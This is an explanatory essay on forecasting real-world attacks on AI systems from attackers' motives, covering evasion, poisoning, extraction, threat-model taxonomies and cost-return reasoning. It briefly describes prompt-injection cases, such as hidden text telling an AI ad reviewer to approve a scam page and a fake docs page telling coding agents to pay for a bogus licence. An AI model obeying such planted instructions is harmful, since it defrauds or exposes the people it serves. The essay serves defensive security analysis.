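# Forecasting attacks on AI systems from what attackers already want

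## What is being forecast, and why is a list of possible attacks not enough?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Some of its early results, from 2004, concern spam filters. Since then, researchers have shown how to mislead image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots. Forecasting attacks is the narrower task of estimating which attacks real people will attempt against a given system over a given period. One way to do this is to start with what those people already want and how they already try to get it.

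Suppose a seller of banned goods, such as unlicensed medicines, has advertised on a large social platform for years despite its rules. Until recently, human reviewers checked the ads. Now an AI system reads the text, examines the picture, follows the link to the seller's page, and approves or rejects each ad. The seller still wants customers. What will the seller try?

Most people would guess that the seller would reword the text, crop the picture or open another account. The seller is invented, but has at least one real counterpart. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a scam page advertising "military" glasses, with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had first reported the page in December 2025. Although a heading calls this a bypass, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text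 fooled an advertisement reviewer in live use. The page is therefore evidence of a motive and an attempt, but not of success.

### The main kinds of attack

A specialist's list of what the seller could try would be much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts more than 11,354 references since 2021 in one preprint archive, as of July 2024. Five kinds of attack matter most for forecasting.

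Evasion means shaping an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, fails to flag it. Someone who wears a wig to get past an online face check is practising evasion, as is a seller who blurs the label on a pill bottle. The resulting input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues define that term as a modified sample, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it more widely, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The wider definition suits forecasting better because it includes inputs made from scratch, such as an advertisement that the seller writes to get past a filter.

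Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in a page, message or file so that an AI system that reads it will obey them. For example, an email might tell the recipient's AI mail assistant to forward other messages to a stranger. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a generative model produce what its developer forbids, for example by asking a chatbot to play a character who has no rules. The jailbreaker is the system's own user, whereas an injection comes from a third party and the user is often the victim. Evasion, injection and jailbreaks are all input-manipulation attacks, meaning that they work through what people feed to a system in use.

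Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to mis-train Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. A firm might put a million sentences through a rival's translation service and train its own product on the results. The NIST definition is narrower and covers only details of a model's structure and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step toward another attack, which is true under either definition. The seller might want a copy of the reviewer to practice against.

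### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, "the reviewer is vulnerable to evasion" is hardly a claim about the world, because it doesn't specify who would evade the reviewer or by what means.

For forecasting, an attacker's goal has to be what they want in the world, such as money, reach, revenge or information. The model's error is at most a means to that goal, and the goal limits which errors are useful. Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by goal, along with capability, knowledge and other things, but a goal in their taxonomy is a property of the system that the attacker violates. The attacker may disrupt the service for others (availability), make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), learn something confidential (privacy) or get round restrictions on use (misuse).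 The medicine seller's evasion, a thief's attack on a face check and a prankster's attack on a road-sign detector are all integrity violations, so we can't tell from the category who would bother to attack. Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard, comes a little closer to motive with three ends: causing damage, hiding something, and making operators lose faith in a system.

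Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about it, including its parameters and training data, and can compute which change to an input will shift the output most. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see the results, but not the model's internals. Grey-box access is anything in between. The seller is at the black-box end and sees only "approved" or "rejected". Some services also return a confidence score, which would make it easier to search for weak spots, but the seller doesn't get one.

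Black-box attackers can still succeed, however. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent search methods, including some that need only the final label, can get past a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real one. But a query count that is small in a laboratory may be too large for an advertiser. A platform could well notice a thousand near-identical submissions from one account, and a forecaster would want to know whether it does.

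The seller's capabilities are separate from its knowledge. The seller controls the advertisement and can submit it. Because the reviewer follows links, the seller also controls a page that the reviewer reads, which is what indirect prompt injection requires. The seller is less likely to influence the training data, since the platform would have to retrain on past advertisements and the seller's share of them would be tiny. The seller could control the model's parameters or source code only through a break-in or a bribe.

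Gilmer and colleagues also consider who goes first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can gather samples of that method and train on them. If the defender has to go first, the model must withstand methods that nobody has yet used on it. The platform has to go first when it launches its advertisement reviewer. After that, the two sides take turns, as the seller alters rejected advertisements and the platform updates the model. A good forecast restores some of the advantage of going second by letting the defender prepare for likely methods before attackers use them.

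### Possible, likely, harmful

Discussions of AI security mix up three questions: whether an attack is possible, meaning that it works when someone competent tries it; whether it is likely, meaning that someone will try it within the period that matters; and how much harm it would do if it worked. Most published research addresses the first question, but forecasting is about the second.

Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries, and they call black-box attacks more practical. A white-box result therefore shows a developer how badly a model can fail, but it is little evidence of whether the medicine seller will ever make it fail that way. They also mention researchers who got past Cylance's AI malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection system, and class both cases as demonstrations that did not lead to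 attacks in the wild.

Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits that were not theirs. This count is direct evidence about how likely such attempts are, though it doesn't show how many succeeded or how many ID.me missed.

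People talk past each other about poisoning because they don't make this distinction. When NIST announced the previous edition of its taxonomy in January 2024, co-author Alina Oprea said that most of the attacks in it were fairly easy to mount and that a few dozen corrupted training samples could be enough for poisoning. The 2025 edition, which she also co-wrote, describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Both statements can be true, since a few dozen samples may be enough to do the damage once they are in the training data, but getting them in may be hard for nearly everyone.

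When the stakes are high, people tend to focus on how much harm an attack would do and neglect how likely it is. The Belfer Center report opens with a terrorist who spends $1.50 to put pieces of tape on stop signs so that self-driving cars mistake them for green lights. The passage vividly describes what the tape might do and how bad the result would be, but the low price does not show that a terrorist would choose tape over the methods terrorists already use.

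A decision needs all three answers because expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm can compute invisible changes to a picture that fool the advertisement reviewer 90% of the time, but only five people a year try it. Plain cropping works only 10% of the time, but sellers try it 20,000 times a year. The sophisticated attack then gets 4.5 bad advertisements a year past the reviewer, and cropping gets 2,000 past. If each success does similar harm, a platform that looked only at success rates would defend against the wrong attack. But if each success of the sophisticated attack did more than about 444 times as much harm as a cropped picture, the sophisticated attack would do more harm overall, and the platform would be wrong to look only at frequency.

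The formula is a simplification, because its terms change together. Attackers repeat what works and abandon what stops working, so a defence changes the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

Even a complete list of attacks does not supply these quantities. Vassilev and colleagues write that their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI systems given the attacks it lists. They also decline to recommend how much risk anyone should accept, because that depends too much on context.

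### From old goals to new attacks

The method for estimating likelihood rests on an inference with three steps.

1. Some actor wants something in the world and already has ways of pursuing it.
2. An AI system now stands in the way of those methods, or offers a shortcut to the same end.
3. The actor adapts familiar tactics to the AI system before trying anything wholly new.

A forecaster who accepts these steps lists the people with a stake in a system's decisions, finds out what they did before the system existed, and works out what each tactic would look like against it. For the medicine seller, the forecaster would rank altered wording, altered pictures and new accounts as most likely. Hidden instructions on the linked page would rank next, since they take little extra work when the seller has to build the page anyway. Poisoning the training data would rank far lower.

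The ID.me episode fits the pattern because benefit fraud and disguise are both much older than face recognition, and the face check was just a new obstacle between fraudsters and the money. Email scammers, similarly, have always wanted to get past filters. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, from the email-security company Sublime Security, reports that the injection the company sees most often tries to make an AI filter treat a malicious message as harmless.

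Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports an example of the shortcut, found by the security company Zscaler. A fake documentation page told AI coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. The same site also tried to scam human developers, so this was an ordinary fraud in which AI agents were additional possible payers.

These cases illustrate the inference but don't prove it. Sublime Security, Zscaler and Unit 42 all sell protection and can report only the attacks they detect. Crude and familiar attacks may be the easiest to detect. The third step is also the weakest, and "familiar" is vague enough to describe almost anything. Some of the attempts on ID.me used deepfakes. Their purpose, impersonation, was old, but a forecaster who had looked only at earlier fraudsters' tools would not have predicted them.

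Gilmer and colleagues propose a similar standard for research. They hold that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one plausible example of a motivated attacker who would follow those rules. They allow for hypothetical future threats but prefer situations suggested by real cases. They describe their own scenarios as sketches, a first step in a longer analysis.

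### Who needs such forecasts

Developers need to rank possible attacks because defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and teach the model to resist them, is expensive and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A developer who trains the advertisement reviewer to resist invisible changes to pictures may cause it to reject honest advertisements by mistake. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on whether anyone is going to make such changes.

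Platforms have to decide whether the model may approve an advertisement on its own, which cases go to a person, and what to log so that they notice a new tactic early. Testers have a fixed number of hours before a release, which they can spend on the attacks that break the model most impressively or on the ones the medicine seller would try in the first week. The two sets of attacks may overlap very little.

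Regulators need forecasts that hold for longer than a platform's, because a regulator's mistake may stay in force for years, while a platform that guesses wrong about the medicine seller can retrain its reviewer within weeks. A forecast of who will want to attack a class of systems, and why, is therefore more useful to a regulator than a prediction of the exact trick attackers will use first. The Belfer Center report proposes making security compliance compulsory for government uses of AI and for high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere. It defines high-risk uses by how severe the consequences of an attack would be. On that test alone, a system that nobody has reason to attack could face the same requirements as one that fraudsters probe every day.

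## How does an attacker's goal narrow down the attack?

A seller of unlicensed medicines could alter an ad in countless ways to get it past an AI reviewer, but most of them wouldn't help sell the medicine. If the picture is too blurred to show what is for sale, the reviewer may approve the ad, but no customer will respond to it. The seller's goal therefore rules out many inputs that would count as successful attacks in a laboratory. It also allows many that researchers have tended to ignore, such as replacing a rejected ad with a completely different one.

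Gilmer and colleagues built a taxonomy around this point, describing an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. The rules specify which error the attacker needs, what the attacker knows, who moves first, whether the game repeats, and which inputs the attacker can submit.

### The rules of the game

A targeted attack succeeds only if it causes one particular error, while any error is enough for an untargeted attack. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to their own face needs a targeted attack, because the phone has to misidentify them as its owner. A pirate who streams a film needs only an untargeted attack, because the copyright filter just has to miss the match, whatever it identifies the film as instead.

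An attacker with only black-box access may also face a limit on queries. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload pornography, leaving them one query per account. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. That assumption suits a worst-case test, but few harassers know a defence's inner workings.

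The order of moves determines whether a defence can be reactive, adapting to past attacks, or has to be proactive. If the game repeats, as it does every day between spammers and spam filters, a reactive defence can be worth having even though it will not last. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to handle spammers' deliberate misspellings of words that filters look for. The filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, but it dealt with what spammers were doing at the time.

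The action space is the set of inputs the attacker can submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, based on whether the attacker has to start from a given example and what conditions the finished input must meet.

| Action space | Starting point | What the finished input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An example the attacker did not choose | A person who compares it with the original cannot detect any change |
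| Content-preserving perturbation | An example the attacker did not choose | The content survives: a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person |
| Non-suspicious input | None | It looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | None | It carries a certain kind of content or payload: a picture of some cat or other, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | None | Nothing |

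Physical limits also restrict an attacker's options, separately from the attacker's goal. Someone who has to wear a mask in front of a camera has fewer options than someone who uploads a file, but either could belong in any row of the table.

### From the goal to the input

Suppose a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the original broadcast and may shut down any that match. The fight has to remain watchable, so the pirate needs a content-preserving perturbation, but the stream doesn't have to look like the original. Viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Gilmer and colleagues note that real pirates make obvious changes like these, and some simply film a television screen.

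A harasser who posts a compromising picture of a particular person also needs the picture to stay recognisable, because the harassment fails if nobody can identify the victim. The audience is the site's other users, whom Gilmer and colleagues class as a neutral third party. They have no reason to put effort into making out a distorted picture, so the harasser probably can't distort the content as much as the pirate can.

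A spammer has no original to preserve and can send any message that delivers the advertisement and gets past the filter, so the input is content-constrained. Some spammers put their text in an image they compose from scratch, which leaves no original image to compare it with. Most recipients don't want the message and will give it only a second or two, so it has to be legible and tempting. A spammer who had to get one particular message through would be closer to the harasser. Malware authors have the same freedom as spammers, except that their payload has to work on a computer and human perception may not matter. Sophisticated ones already encrypt the payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it.

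A content troll, as Gilmer and colleagues use the term, wants to get any objectionable picture or video onto a social network. If the filter stops one, the troll can try another. Large and obvious edits are fine as long as the offensive content stays recognisable, so this is again a content-constrained input. Here, though, the people the troll hopes to upset can report the post, and how soon they do so may matter as much as how the classifier labels it.

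A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition doesn't have to preserve any particular content in the input. No one else is watching, so the thief may show the camera a mask, a photograph or an abstract pattern. The input is unconstrained, although the thief still has to make the object and get it past a sensor that may measure depth.

An attacker needs non-suspicious inputs when the people watching would stop an attack but don't know exactly what to look for. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from an area where cameras check every face and guards watch for odd behaviour. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face shows, so the group can use any disguise that looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the same people with the same goal could wear anything, and the input would be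 unconstrained. A forecaster therefore has to know who is watching the system as well as what the attacker wants.

The medicine seller is in a similar position to the spammer. The ad must include an offer and a way to buy. But people who are already looking for the product will tolerate odd spelling and coded words that would put off anyone else.

### The objective that most researchers used

Nearly every paper on defences against perturbations that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed used rules that match none of these cases. The attacker receives a random example from the data and looks for the most damaging change below a certain size:

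$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the starting example, such as a picture written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds $\delta$, a list of changes to those values. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The "arg max" is the permitted change that makes the loss greatest, which is called $\delta_{adv}$.

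The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, no pixel value may change by more than 0.3. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with $p = 0$, it is the number of pixels that change. Researchers then report how often the model gets $x + \delta_{adv}$ wrong across many examples. Finding the true maximum is usually intractable, so the typical optimised attack relies on a search algorithm. A defence can therefore look strong because the search missed changes that would have fooled the model. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported.

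The limit on the size of a change to an input keeps the correct label the same. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of someone who paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign. A model that then reads "yield" has made no mistake. If the change is tiny, researchers can assume that the original label still applies without asking anyone to check.

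*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers don't need a starting image. A model has to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker may submit any image. Because a new image has no existing label, a panel of people must agree unanimously that it shows, say, a bird before the answer "bicycle" counts against the model. The model may decline to answer on up to 20% of a set of ordinary images, but it has to get the rest right. The judging takes human labour, so the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. Researchers avoid this work when they use a norm to limit changes to an already labelled image, which probably explains much of the norm's popularity.

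However, the formula is a bad fit for the attackers described above. The spammer and the phone thief have no $x$. The troll chooses $x$ and can pick one the model already gets wrong. The pirate and the harasser have a fixed $x$, but the norm does not measure what they care about. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. Raising $\epsilon$ to allow such changes doesn't solve the problem, because of two pictures at the same distance from the original, one can look almost untouched and the other badly degraded.

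Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence built for the standard rules against a different goal. They chose the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. As a stand-in for the harasser's goal, they required only that the digit stay readable. When they changed the background freely but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched, the defence failed every time. They also drew lines across the image at random angles, which required no knowledge of the model's internals or training data, and found an error after a median of six tries. The images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that any $\epsilon$ large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, so no choice of $\epsilon$ could have expressed the harasser's constraint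 even on this toy problem. A real moderation classifier might do better or worse.

Gilmer and colleagues call the troll's approach of submitting ordinary pictures until one gets through the test set attack, because it exploits the errors a model makes on normal test data. Many of the defences they surveyed increase those errors, which makes the troll's attack easier while making the standard attack harder. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on which attackers the model faces. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers using the specified kind of perturbation are present at least 7.1% of the time. A forecast of attacks would have to estimate how often those attackers are present. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether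 attackers can find them easily and use them again.

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and not a perfect match for real threats, but defend it as a well-defined exercise. Resistance to small changes does not guarantee resistance to realistic ones, but a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. They also give reasons other than security for this kind of research. It can reveal rare failures that random testing would miss, and show how far machine perception falls short of human perception. These are good reasons to use the formula when testing a model, but not reasons to expect the pirate or the spammer to use it.

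### An attacker who has to go unnoticed

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and had found no compelling example. Many attackers would benefit from a subtle change, which could give them deniability or more time before anyone notices. But an attacker who only prefers a subtle change can use an obvious one, or a different starting point, if the subtle one fails.

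Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019), in *AdVersarial*, replied that visual ad blockers, which recognise online ads by their appearance and hide them, fit the description. Their opponents are publishers, who run the websites, and ad networks, which fill the advertising space on them. Both stand to lose money when ads are hidden, but they can't use every attack that would work. The US Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies elsewhere require ads to be clearly recognisable, so a label such as "Sponsored" has to stay legible. A publisher who makes a page ugly or hard to use may also drive readers away. An ad network has to run its clients' ads, so it can't keep trying new ones until the blocker misses one.

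The attack therefore has to leave the page more or less intact for the reader. Readers are also a resistant audience, since they installed a blocker because they did not want the ads. Publishers and ad networks know the blocker unusually well because it runs on the reader's computer, and anyone can download a copy and study it. They can take their time preparing an attack, whereas the blocker has to decide while the page loads.

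Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers taken from or modelled on existing research and products, using changes that readers would not notice. They succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier and the attack. In one test they acted as a publisher who cannot change the ads but controls the rest of the page. They put a nearly transparent pattern over the whole page, and the classifier missed every ad in their test screenshots.

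Even in this case, the norm is an imperfect guide. One classifier recognised the AdChoices logo, which the advertising industry uses to mark ads, by comparing a coarse pattern of light and dark that tiny pixel changes do not affect. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which did not change how it looked on the page.

They call ad blocking a "perfect example" of the standard threat model, which may be a little too strong. Readers never see the unaltered page, so they have nothing to compare the altered one with. A visible change could serve a publisher just as well if it passed for part of the design. One of their own attacks adds a harmless-looking footer that the blocker mistakes for an ad and removes, allowing the publisher to detect the blocker. In Gilmer's terms, the footer is closer to a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable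 one.

Websites were already using less sophisticated methods. Facebook repeatedly rewrote the page code behind its "Sponsored" label so that blockers searching the code could not find the word, while readers saw no difference. A forecaster who started from the company's goal and legal duties could have predicted that the label would stay and that the change would be invisible. But Facebook did this by changing page code, without an optimised perturbation. It also hid fake ad labels inside ordinary users' posts so that blockers would remove the posts and break the page. A forecaster who assumed that Facebook would never spoil the page for its own users would have missed this. The law seems to have constrained Facebook more than concern for its users did.

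### Goals that need no model error

All of these derivations assume that the attacker can succeed only by making the model give a wrong answer. Gilmer and colleagues state this assumption and warn that the game may be missing something important about the system's security if the attacker has an easier route that needs no error, such as knocking over a stop sign instead of doctoring it.

The assumption can fail even for attackers who deal with the model directly. A publisher could fill a page with thousands of dummy images so that an ad blocker runs out of time before it reaches the real ads, which would then appear without the blocker misclassifying any image. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that readers might blame the publisher for the slow page, but they take Facebook's efforts to break pages as a sign that some ad networks might use such tactics anyway.

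Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack on a voice assistant, which is a clearer case. An attacker wants a device in someone's home to unlock a door or buy something, and disguises the command as innocent sound in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The disguise is useful only if someone is in the room to hear the command and the device does not read it back aloud. If the house is empty, the attacker can play the words "unlock the door" in a clear voice. The device will transcribe them correctly and may well obey, so even a perfect speech recogniser would not stop the attack.

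## Do attackers take the cheapest route?

Suppose a vandal wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction. Researchers have designed stickers that make an image classifier misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the vandal would bother with them. The stickers take effort and expertise to make, and they may not fool the cars' model, which the vandal has probably never had access to. A change in the light or the viewing angle may also spoil the effect. The vandal could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and a photograph in the paper shows that people already do it.

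Carmakers have to build cars that cope safely with a missing stop sign, because signs blow down in the wind and some junctions that should have one don't. A car that can do that is also better protected against stickers on signs. A classifier that resists stickers but misses more signs without them could easily make the car less safe overall.

The cheapest attack is no use to an attacker if it achieves only part of the goal. Researchers have designed glasses that make a face recogniser mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to use this idea at a checkpoint where a guard also looks at faces. They expect the attacker to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which would fool both the guard and the camera. The disguise probably costs more, but the glasses would not get the attacker past the guard.

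### The return on an attack

A simple formula gives the return on a route:

$$R = n(pv - c) - F$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the share that succeed, $v$ is the value of each success to the attacker, and $c$ is the cost of each attempt. $F$ is the set-up cost before the first attempt, including the time spent learning a method and building or buying the tools.

Take the medicine seller again, with invented numbers. Each ad that gets past the AI reviewer is worth $20. The seller can reword rejected ads by hand or pay for software to search for changes that make the reviewer wrongly approve them.

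| | Rewording by hand | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, $p$ | 5% | 15% |
| Cost per attempt, $c$ | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Set-up cost, $F$ | $0 | $5,000 |
| Average gain per attempt, $pv - c$ | $0.50 | $2.95 |
| Return on 1,000 attempts | $500 | −$2,050 |
| Return on 5,000 attempts | $2,500 | $9,750 |

The optimised attack succeeds three times as often as the manual one and costs a tenth as much per attempt, but it costs $5,000 to set up. Its average gain is $2.45 higher per attempt, so the seller does better by hand until about 2,041 attempts ($5,000 divided by $2.45). If the set-up cost fell to $500, perhaps because AI tools could write the software, the crossover would drop to about 204 attempts. A seller who places 1,000 ads a year would then switch, even though neither the reviewer nor the attack had improved or worsened.

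The platform has some control over $n$. Banning accounts after a few rejections may keep the seller from reaching the crossover, which would discourage the optimised attack without making the platform's model more accurate. Frequent retraining can have a similar effect. If each update breaks the optimised attack and forces the seller to pay the full set-up cost again, the seller needs another 2,041 attempts before the next update to come out ahead. An update may also spoil the seller's favourite wordings, but the seller had spent very little on them.

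The same formula can favour sophisticated attacks. Suppose an intelligence agency has one chance to get a file past a filter, and success is worth $1 million to it. With the success rates and costs in the table, the simple method returns about $50,000 on average and the optimised one about $145,000, so the set-up cost hardly matters. The model therefore predicts elaborate attacks from people who make many attempts or value a single success very highly. Most everyday attackers probably do neither.

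The formula leaves out the risk of arrest and is hard to apply to harassers and others whose goals have no monetary value. It also treats the success rate as known, but the seller has only a fair idea of how often rewording works and can only guess how often software would work if nobody has tried it on this reviewer. That uncertainty gives the seller another reason to stick with rewording.

### Set-up costs in ordinary cybercrime

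People who attack thousands of strangers at once need a method that is profitable on average. A thief who watches one letterbox for a month might intercept a bank card, but watching a million letterboxes would cost far more than the cards are worth. Many weaknesses that look alarming in a single case are therefore useless to criminals who target many people.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied how set-up costs affect attacks on ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Earlier studies they cite found that mass attacks on the web relied on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. That figure is hard to reconcile with standard security advice, which assumes that attackers will eventually use any serious flaw.

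In their model, an attacker who already has a working exploit has to decide when to pay for a new one. The old exploit brings in less over time because owners gradually patch their machines. Keeping it going costs almost nothing, so the attacker can afford to wait. The best time to switch is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\, N\right)$$

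where $C$ is the cost of developing the new exploit, $r$ is the revenue from each compromised machine, and $N$ is the number of target machines. $\Delta\theta$ is the additional share of those machines that the new exploit would reach. Owners patch at the rate $\lambda$, and $\delta$ measures how much less the attacker values money that comes later. The formula applies only when the expression in brackets is at least 1, since otherwise the waiting time would be negative.

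An attacker waits longer to switch to a new exploit if it costs more to develop, and switches sooner if it reaches more new machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches almost no new machines, so $\Delta\theta$ is close to zero and the attacker has little reason to build it. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits.

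They tested these predictions on records from more than a million computers that ran Symantec security products, with up to three years of attacks per machine. They paired successive attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same vulnerability. Repeats were the most common kind of pair. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

Attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception to the rule. Allodi and colleagues compared the code and found that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed. Developing it took almost no effort, so the case fits the model rather well.

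Symantec's data dates from 2013 or earlier, and the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers. They exclude groups that carefully prepare an attack on one valuable target, and they mention that payment-card criminals quickly update their small set of exploits. The data supports the general idea that mass attackers reuse what works, but none of it concerns attacks on machine learning, and any estimate of how long these attackers would take to adopt an optimised attack would be a guess.

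### Spam and malware

Spammers send enormous numbers of messages, so by the return formula they have more reason than most attackers to invest in set-up. Yet they use simple tricks like misspelling words and sending text as images. They can also use a good-word attack, padding a message with words common in ordinary mail so that it scores as more legitimate on a filter that adds up a score for each word.

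These tricks suit spammers because software can apply them to millions of messages at almost no cost, and the same misspelling may get past several companies' filters. Once a filter starts catching that misspelling, spammers lose very little and can try another. An attack tuned to one company's filter might work better for a while, but spammers would have to recover its cost before the company updated the filter.

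Malware authors have an even more convenient method called packing, in which software compresses or encrypts a malicious program so that it looks different to a detector but still does the same thing when it runs. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found this could be automated within minutes, and it works whichever vulnerability the malware exploits. They treat its cost as negligible but warn that this could change if companies widely deployed detectors that recognise every variant of an attack. As long as packing works, malware authors have little reason to use a more elaborate way of misleading a classifier.

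Companies that use statistical malware detectors often expect determined attackers to get past them, according to Gilmer and colleagues. Such a detector can still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers or send suspicious files to the right expert. It can also discourage attackers if it relies on features that are hard for them to change.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A gradient measures how a small change to each part of an input would alter a machine-learning model's output. Many optimised attacks in the research literature use white-box access to calculate the gradient and find the most damaging change.

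At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team included academics and employees of Meta, Norton Research Group and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, so it had access to evidence that outsiders rarely see.

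They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or gradient calculations. This is fairly weak evidence by itself. An incident can appear in the database only if someone notices it and makes it public, and a company whose filter misses a doctored input may never find out why.

Next, a well-known cybersecurity company gave the researchers data from a commercial phishing detector that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which a human expert then had to examine. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The poster for the paper attributes most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted, so the creators of many of these pages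 may not have intended to confuse the detector.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a small subset of the remaining pages by hand. These pages used evasion techniques that had been familiar for decades, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), who later used the same collection in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, report that some had blurred logos or patterned backgrounds. They describe all 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, but in the original slides the pages are described only as ones the detector was uncertain about. This difference affects any estimate of the success rate, because a page sent to a human reviewer has not yet got through.

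#### Attacking a system with several layers

A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attacks that submit many queries to find a weak spot. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, but few events get that far. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions succeed, after huge effort.

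This makes an optimised attack harder to develop as well as harder to carry out. The system responds with a delay, and its response combines the effects of several layers. A spammer whose post disappears may not know whether a model rejected the text, a rule flagged the account, or a person complained. The query-based methods that work in laboratories depend on seeing how each change affected the model's answer. Without that information, a spammer would need many more attempts, which the first layers are designed to detect.

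#### A contest that counted queries

The third case study concerns a 2021 evasion contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages rather than an optimisation algorithm.

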